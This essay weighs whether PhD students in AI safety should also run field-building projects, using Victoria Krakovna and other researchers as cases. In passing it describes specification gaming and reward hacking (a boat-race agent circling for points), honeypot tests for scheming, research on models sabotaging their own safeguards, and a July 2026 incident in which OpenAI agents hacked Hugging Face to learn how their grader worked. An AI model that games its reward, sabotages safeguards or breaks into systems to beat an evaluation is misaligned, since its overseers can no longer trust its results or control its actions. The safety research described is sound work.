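Krakovna continued field-building when she became a full-time researcher. In December 2016, between the thesis and her first years at DeepMind, she wrote *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* for FLI's website. In it, she welcomed new collections of practice environments for AI systems, partly because researchers could use them to test safety. OpenAI had already used one to demonstrate "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.

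According to the speaker biography in Tufts University's *Paradigms of AI alignment*, she is often best known for her public list of such cases, which she calls specification gaming. In a typical example, a program in a boat race earns points by circling to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finishes the course. The list gave real examples of what had been an abstract worry, and it reached people outside AI safety. In *AI and safety*, Schaefer, an MIT research engineer, recommended it to a mailing list on system safety in November 2018.

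Her later field-building has been closer to teaching. In early 2025 she helped release a 75-minute course on the safety of artificial general intelligence, with recorded talks and exercises for students, researchers and professionals. The same year she supervised four junior researchers at LASR Labs, a London training programme, on a project about controlling misaligned AI. She also mentors at MATS, another programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers. This work takes far less administration than a conference or a grant competition, and it draws on her own research.

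As of late 2026, she is a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI Safety & Alignment team and sits on FLI's board. Her MATS mentor profile says she currently focuses on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals, and AI control, which means keeping a system safe even if its goals are wrong. She tests whether models scheme against their developers, partly with "honeypots", situations staged to give a model a chance to misbehave. Her thesis had a rather different aim, as she tried to make the inner workings of models understandable.

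On LessWrong, where she posts as Vika, she has recently shared work on whether AI models would sabotage their own safeguards given the chance. Another post discusses an incident in July 2026 in which about a thousand of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how their evaluation grader worked. The incident is a much larger case of the kind of behaviour she began listing years earlier. On her Bluesky account, vkrakovna.bsky.social, she names both DeepMind and FLI and says her views represent neither.

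## Deciding whether to combine a PhD with field-building

Krakovna has published some advice for students, though not on whether to found an organisation. In her Future of Life Institute profile, answering a question about women entering AI safety, she recommends choosing a PhD supervisor who is a supportive mentor as well as a good researcher, and asking the supervisor's current students what it is like to work with them. She also recommends internships to learn about other problems and research environments. She tells students to leave room for long stretches of concentrated research, because "it's easy to get overcommitted to non-research activities". She says women are especially at risk because event organisers who want more diversity often ask them to do more, and she advises them not to feel bad about declining many of these requests.

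Krakovna advises students to decline things so that they can concentrate on whatever matters most to them. Her own work in 2015, when she helped to organise a conference, a symposium and several dinners, is consistent with this because FLI evidently mattered a great deal to her. Her advice is a clearer argument against taking on many panels and committees than against one large project that the student has chosen.

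### Whether the project is needed, and who pays

Before starting anything, a student should find out whether someone else is already doing it. Ngo (2023) wrote in *AGI safety career advice* that when some obviously good thing isn't happening in AI safety, the usual reason is that nobody has got around to it. A friend of his had worked at four leading research organisations, each time in a job that didn't exist until she suggested that the organisation hire someone like her.

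Ngo made an exception for outreach and political advocacy. AI safety has many more supporters than researchers, and he worried that advocates with little technical knowledge would dominate the discussion and seem overconfident. FLI, which Krakovna helped to start, began as an outreach organisation, so his exception covers its closest modern equivalent. His objection applies less strongly to a machine-learning student, who would know more of the technical detail than most advocates.

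His friend's example also suggests a simple test, which is to write to the organisations closest to the idea and offer to do the work for them. If one accepts, the student gets colleagues and a payroll and doesn't need to found anything. If several reply that the work would be useful but they have no time to supervise it, that is some evidence of a real gap. An introductory course would probably fail the test now, because the Center for AI Safety already runs one that aims to train more than a thousand people.

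Krakovna's co-founders supplied FLI's early money and many of its contacts. A student without such partners has to find both, but a PhD stipend that covers living costs lets a project start before it can pay anyone. Small grants can also help. In July 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, received $30,103, or about $3,300 a month, for nine months of independent safety research alongside his degree, according to the grant record *Marius Hobbhahn*. The terms of a stipend or student visa may restrict outside work, so it is worth checking them before committing time to a project.

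### Choosing a role and a number of hours

Founding an organisation is only one way to build a field, and a demanding one. Krakovna has praised a much smaller effort that needed no website, budget or volunteers. During his PhD, a researcher she calls David had many conversations about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. She thinks David deserves a lot of credit for Bengio taking AI risk seriously.

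Adam Gleave, who began a PhD in AI at Berkeley in 2017, also took on limited roles. Gleave lists about two hours a week of career mentoring in 2018 and 2019, then two years on a small team that directed more than $6 million in grants for the Long-Term Future Fund. Both roles put Gleave in touch with people across the field without making Gleave responsible for keeping an organisation going.

For a student who does want to run something, it helps to add up the hours. The figures below are an illustration and not Krakovna's own hours. They assume 50 working weeks a year for two and a half years, roughly the time between FLI's founding and her thesis, and count 2,000 hours as a year of full-time work. At 10 hours a week:

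10 × 50 × 2.5 = 1,250 hours, and 1,250 ÷ 2,000 = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months

| Hours a week | Total hours | Full-time equivalent | Share of a five-year PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,250 | 7.5 months | 12.5% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 15 months | 25% |

A student who spends 10 hours a week on the project could do much of that work on evenings and weekends, or finish the PhD a few months late. At 20 hours, the project takes up half of a normal working week for half of the degree. That student is effectively doing a part-time PhD and ought to arrange it as one, with a later finishing date or a period of leave.

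A field-building project's effect on research depends as much on which hours it takes as on how many. In *A PhD, in Data (Part 1)*, a student who logged their working time reports managing only 10–20 hours of deep work in a typical week. Professional responsibilities took a quarter of the student's time overall, which would be 10 hours in a 40-hour week. Ten hours of email and event planning might fit around the research, but if they came out of the best part of each morning, they could remove half or all of the week's deep work. This is one person's log, but most people who have tried to write a thesis will recognise the limit on concentration.

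Some of the time spent on field-building can also serve the PhD. In April 2018 Rohin Shah, a PhD student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), started the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of new research. Each issue took him about 15 hours, and the first year took 700–800. But he wanted to read many of the papers anyway, so he estimated that the newsletter added only 300–400 hours. Even that was comparable to the time he had spent on two research projects combined, including writing the papers.

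The newsletter also took more of his time as his degree went on. It took four or five extra hours a week at first and eight to ten a year later, when he felt less need to read so widely. He was unsure what readers got from it, since few of his 889 subscribers ever commented, and he thought the boost to his reputation alone would not have justified the time.

Some of Krakovna's work for FLI probably contributed to her PhD too, because meeting researchers at its events influenced her thesis. A student who can choose between tasks should take the ones that involve reading papers or talking to researchers, and find someone else as early as possible for tasks that don't help the thesis, such as booking caterers.

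### The supervisor, the handover and the warning signs

*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, warns that a student's quality of life and learning both depend on the supervisor, and that it is hard to judge in advance whether a supervisor will be good. Like Krakovna, it suggests asking frank questions of people who have worked with the supervisor. Ngo adds that the supervisor should be keen to supervise research relevant to alignment, even if they work on something else.

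A supervisor who likes the topic may still object to a student running an organisation. They may also agree to a vague request, such as "I'd like to do some outreach", and resent it later. A definite request would be better, such as 10 hours a week until the end of the third year, with a review after six months. The student should also say what will happen if a conference and a paper deadline fall in the same week.

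It is best to plan a handover before the project needs one. FLI was advertising for paid help about a year after its launch, and Shah's newsletter reached a similar point after 17 months. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) reports that by September 2019 the newsletter had eight people writing summaries, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt had taken over from Shah as publisher, and the team had standardised its procedures. Shah still had about a year of his PhD left, according to the dates in CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, so the handover came early enough to help him.

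Shah also limited his commitment by privately promising only six months of the newsletter at first. He later changed this to a rolling three months, so that he could always decide to stop, but not abruptly. This seems a good arrangement for a student, whose circumstances can change with one bad set of results, but it does not ensure that a project lasts. The latest episode Shah lists in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* is number 173, from July 2022. FLI, which had a board and large donors, outlasted its founders' volunteer work by many years.

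The most worrying sign is a thesis that makes no progress while the other work goes well. One founder of the research company Arb started it near the end of the second year of a machine-learning PhD at Bristol, and spent most of 2022 abroad setting it up. In January 2024, more than four years into the degree, this student had hardly begun the thesis and hired a project manager to force progress on it. The writing took 227 hours, and the student submitted in June. It turned out well, but partly because the student already had published papers to build on. A student without papers could not have caught up so quickly.

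Earlier, smaller signs can include leaving co-authors' comments unanswered for weeks, telling the supervisor about a missed deadline only after it has passed, or being able to describe the organisation's next three tasks in detail but not the next experiment. Running an organisation feels productive, so it is hard for the student to notice if deep work is disappearing. Keeping a rough time log for a fortnight each term would show whether it is. If two logs in a row show almost no deep work, the student should cut the project's hours or take formal leave from the degree.

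### Founding later, and leaving

Gleave also co-founded an organisation, the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, but he waited until January 2022, the year he finished his PhD. Few students would have been better placed to found something sooner. His supervisor was Stuart Russell, and by then he had done two internships at DeepMind, each of which led to a paper, and had won an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Open Philanthropy's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the terms as tuition, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 of research support each year until the end of the fifth year.

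Hobbhahn's degree and his organisation overlapped more awkwardly. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which studies the risk of AI systems scheming against their developers, and he was running it while his website still described him as writing his thesis. But he too had tried smaller things first. He led a team of 12 that organised a symposium for 100 people, set up a programme connecting newcomers with senior AI safety experts, and worked part-time for Epoch, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

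His thesis topic, faster methods for Bayesian machine learning, was not closely related to Apollo's work. But in Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, he says he learned many of the foundations for that work in Tübingen, and he praises the talks and the access to professors. He was likely to speak kindly of his old institution in an interview with it, but good departments ordinarily offer these benefits, and a founder who skips the PhD has to find them elsewhere.

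Dan Hendrycks, who did his PhD at Berkeley, founded the Center for AI Safety after completing the degree, according to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*. His case is therefore better evidence for finishing a PhD first than for combining it with field-building.

Jaime Sevilla began a PhD at Aberdeen in 2020 on explaining the reasoning of Bayesian networks, a topic close to Krakovna's. Unlike her, he put the degree on hold. He lists it as "Paused in 2022", the year he co-founded Epoch with the rest of his research group. His *Bahamian Adventures* describes the months after he left as among the most hectic and exciting of his career. He had hoped to coordinate a research group one day, and doing so five years sooner than he expected made him slightly nervous about taking on too much.

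He had reason to be nervous. He badly underestimated a modelling project for Open Philanthropy and later thought he should have worked on it full-time. He also agreed to write an article but never finished editing it, and did nothing with private data that the forecasting site Metaculus had given him. His remedies, much like Krakovna's advice, were to accept requests more carefully and to set aside blocks of time when nobody could book a meeting. Leaving the PhD had freed some of his time, but he still overcommitted. Leaving does not seem to have harmed his career, since Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* lists him as chief executive and includes an article from May 2026.

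None of these people founded an organisation in the first year of a PhD. Before founding one, Gleave and Hobbhahn took on roles they could have dropped without much harm. Starting with a small project is probably safer for most students, and they will learn from it whether they enjoy this kind of work.

### How far Krakovna's success carries over

Krakovna's counterfactual impact, meaning the difference her work made compared with what would have happened without it, is much smaller than the sum of FLI's achievements. Her senior co-founders were already looking for a project, so if she had declined, FLI would most likely have started later or in a different form, with fewer volunteers. Even a short delay might have mattered, because the Puerto Rico conference was only seven months after the launch. But another volunteer might have stepped in within weeks, and there is no good way to tell.

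The effect on her own career is just as uncertain, since her credentials might have got her a job at DeepMind anyway. A talented student today might have similar credentials and, with luck, equally well-connected co-founders, but the field is no longer nearly empty, as it was when FLI started.

There is also a selection effect, meaning that the cases examined are not typical of everyone who tried. Suppose 100 students start organisations, 10 of the organisations survive, and the other 90 students each lose a year. Someone who interviewed only the founders of the 10 surviving organisations would conclude that founding an organisation goes well with a PhD. The examples of Gleave, Hobbhahn and Sevilla do little to correct this bias because they, like Krakovna, are known for organisations that succeeded. Sevilla left his degree, but he left it for one of those organisations.

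Students whose project closed quietly, or who gave up on both the project and the PhD, have little reason to write about it, so their cases are missing. A PhD is risky even without a second job. In the Arb founder's group of ten at Bristol, four left before the end, for whatever reasons. A student who wants a better estimate of the odds than famous examples can give could look for people whose projects failed and ask how many hours they were working when things went wrong.

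### Whether a long degree still makes sense in 2026

In 2018 the standard advice was to get the PhD. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) quotes Leike, then on DeepMind's safety team, recommending a PhD in machine learning because the field was shortest of people there. 80,000 Hours still treats a PhD as almost the default for people who want to lead research, but now says that many other jobs do not need one and that strong software engineers could apply for some of them straight away.

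There are also more ways into AI safety. Evans, who runs the non-profit Truthful AI in Berkeley, advertised a fellowship starting in January 2026 and expected to hire some of the fellows permanently. The Center for AI Safety has offered a three-month fellowship on AI's effects on society. These programmes let a student test an interest in safety during a summer or a term of leave. Fellowships are not always dependable, though. Open Philanthropy, for example, paused the PhD fellowship that Gleave had held.

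It is harder to judge whether there is time for a PhD. 80,000 Hours estimates that a PhD takes four to six years and thinks AI could plausibly transform society by the end of the 2030s. It argues that this should not affect the choice much, because how well a path suits someone matters more than a few years' delay, the dates are very uncertain, and students can do useful work during a PhD and drop out if the evidence changes. But forecasters have since moved their dates much closer, and some now expect very capable AI within the length of a single degree. Ngo was already worried in 2023 that a PhD would take up too much of the time left, so he wanted students to be sure they could work on alignment during the degree and not only after it.

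A rough calculation shows where the two views part. Suppose that a year of safety work without a PhD is worth 1 unit. A year during the PhD is worth d, a year after it is worth m, and T is the number of years before AI changes things so much that further work no longer counts. If T is more than five, a five-year PhD is worth more than starting a job now when:

5d + m(T − 5) > T

With 13 years left and PhD years worth half as much as years in a job, the degree is worthwhile if it makes later work about 1.3 times as valuable. With seven years left, it has to make later work 2.25 times as valuable, or 1.5 times if the PhD years are worth 0.8 each. With five years or fewer, the degree is worthwhile only if the student does more good during it than in a job. The model is crude, since people also get better at jobs and work done late may still matter, but it shows that 80,000 Hours' point about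 useful work during the PhD matters more as forecasts shorten.

Field-building can make the years of a PhD more valuable, but not all of it produces results soon enough. Persuading first-year undergraduates to work on AI safety may produce researchers in six or seven years. Bringing together people who already work on related problems, as Krakovna did with her dinners for grant recipients, can lead to a collaboration within months. A student who expects very capable AI soon has good reason to prefer the second kind of project, and to choose a thesis topic that would be worthwhile even if the degree ended halfway through.
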